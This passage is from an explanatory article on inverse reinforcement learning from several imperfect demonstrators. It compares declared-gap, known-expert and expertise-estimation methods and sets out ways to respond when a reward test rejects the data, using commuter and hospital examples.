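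In a second experiment, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that need up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model preferred a perfect answer to one with a single wrong tool in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five, averaging 70 per cent. The soft model averaged 32 per cent, and a constant reward would score 50 per cent. In both experiments the demonstrators had different blind spots, so each could fill gaps in the others' knowledge. Adding demonstrators would have helped much less if they had all shared the same false belief.

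The main weakness is that the analyst has to know the gaps. A gap is measured in the demonstrator's own reward, which the analyst is trying to find, so a credible bound usually needs some outside measure of performance. The values don't have to be exact. Kim and colleagues declared a gap of 0.1 for every demonstrator on the grid, including the one who knew every shortcut and had a true gap of zero. For unknown gaps, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and lowering them while checking how well the reward performs and whether the constraints begin to fail. This may produce a useful reward, but an analyst who has adjusted the gaps until something fits cannot cite the fit as evidence that the gaps were right.

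The intersection can be empty only if the analyst has excluded constant rewards, for example by narrowing the reward class or by requiring one demonstrator to outperform another by a known margin. If it is empty, and the environment and any added margins are right, then the declared gaps or the reward class must be wrong. For example, declaring a gap of six minutes for the ring-road driver leaves the intersection empty, because her gap is at least seven minutes under every reward in the commuter's class. A linear program can find the smallest total increase in the declared gaps that makes the intersection non-empty, which suggests whose gap to check first.

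Poiani and colleagues also use declared gaps, but they need one demonstrator who is optimal. The other demonstrators' behaviour limits how bad the actions the expert avoids can be. Suppose the expert takes the motorway, which implies that $c$ is at most 20, and a second driver with the same tastes takes the back road and loses at most two minutes. Then $4-0.2c\le 2$, so $c$ lies between 10 and 20. A weaker demonstrator who behaves like the expert adds no further constraint on the reward.

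This approach suits cases like Poiani and colleagues' example of a racing team, where a professional drives alongside test drivers and promising amateurs. It is risky when the analyst is unsure who the expert is. If the supposed expert takes the back road because of a false belief about jams, every feasible reward has $c$ at 20 or more. The set of feasible rewards then excludes the true reward, and adding demonstrators can only narrow the set further.

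The method in Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, requires neither declared gaps nor a known expert. Kim and colleagues describe this line of work as estimating each demonstrator's expertise from the data and giving more weight to those who seem reliable. This helps when demonstrators differ in how carefully they choose, but a shared mistake can look like expertise. Suppose eight commuters overestimate jams and take the back road on 95 per cent of mornings, while two know the true figure and take the motorway on 95 per cent of mornings. If each person has a separate β that cannot be negative, the most likely explanation is that the back road really is better, the eight are experts and the other two choose at random.

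### Choosing a response

The cause of a rejection matters only if the remaining explanations call for different decisions. If the commuter took the ring road because her map was out of date or because she was still exploring, the analyst should recommend the motorway either way. But if she may have taken it for the view, the analyst needs to know more before recommending a road.

**Discarding data** is appropriate when the reason does not depend on the test, such as a faulty sensor, a practice period or a trip that somebody else drove. Removing whatever fails the test guarantees a pass and can cause harm. If the analyst of the hospital data dropped the patients who received treatment A, the remaining data would fit perfectly, but a system trained on them would give treatment B to every patient with low blood pressure.

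The analyst should **widen the reward class** when the person defends the behaviour after seeing the facts and makes the same trade-off elsewhere. This is often the right repair, because one missing feature can make optimal behaviour look suboptimal. But adding features never increases the smallest gap, even if the person doesn't care about those features, so the analyst should test the wider class on choices that were not used to design it.

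**Modelling the bias** is reasonable when evidence other than the fit indicates its type, such as a bet that exposes a false belief or a booking that Alice makes and later breaks. Simulations by Chan and colleagues and by Giles and Chan both suggest that a roughly right model of the demonstrator is much better than the wrong kind of model. Trying one bias after another until the data fit gives little protection against choosing the wrong kind, because changing the planner can always offset a change in the reward and leave the fit the same.

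**Collecting preferences** is useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour but lead to different advice, as with a commuter who may hate traffic jams or only overestimate them. With several demonstrators, a ranking of their performances may be easier to obtain than a stated estimate of how far each falls short of optimal, provided some are better than others.

Sometimes the analyst has to act before the cause is clear. Suppose the ring-road commuter is equally likely to be wrong about the travel times or to value the view at ten minutes a trip. Sending her down the motorway leaves her seven minutes better off in the first case and the equivalent of three minutes worse off in the second. Telling her the two travel times and letting her choose gains her the same seven minutes if she was mistaken and leaves her no worse off if she was not. Her choice the next morning is also evidence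 about which case is true.
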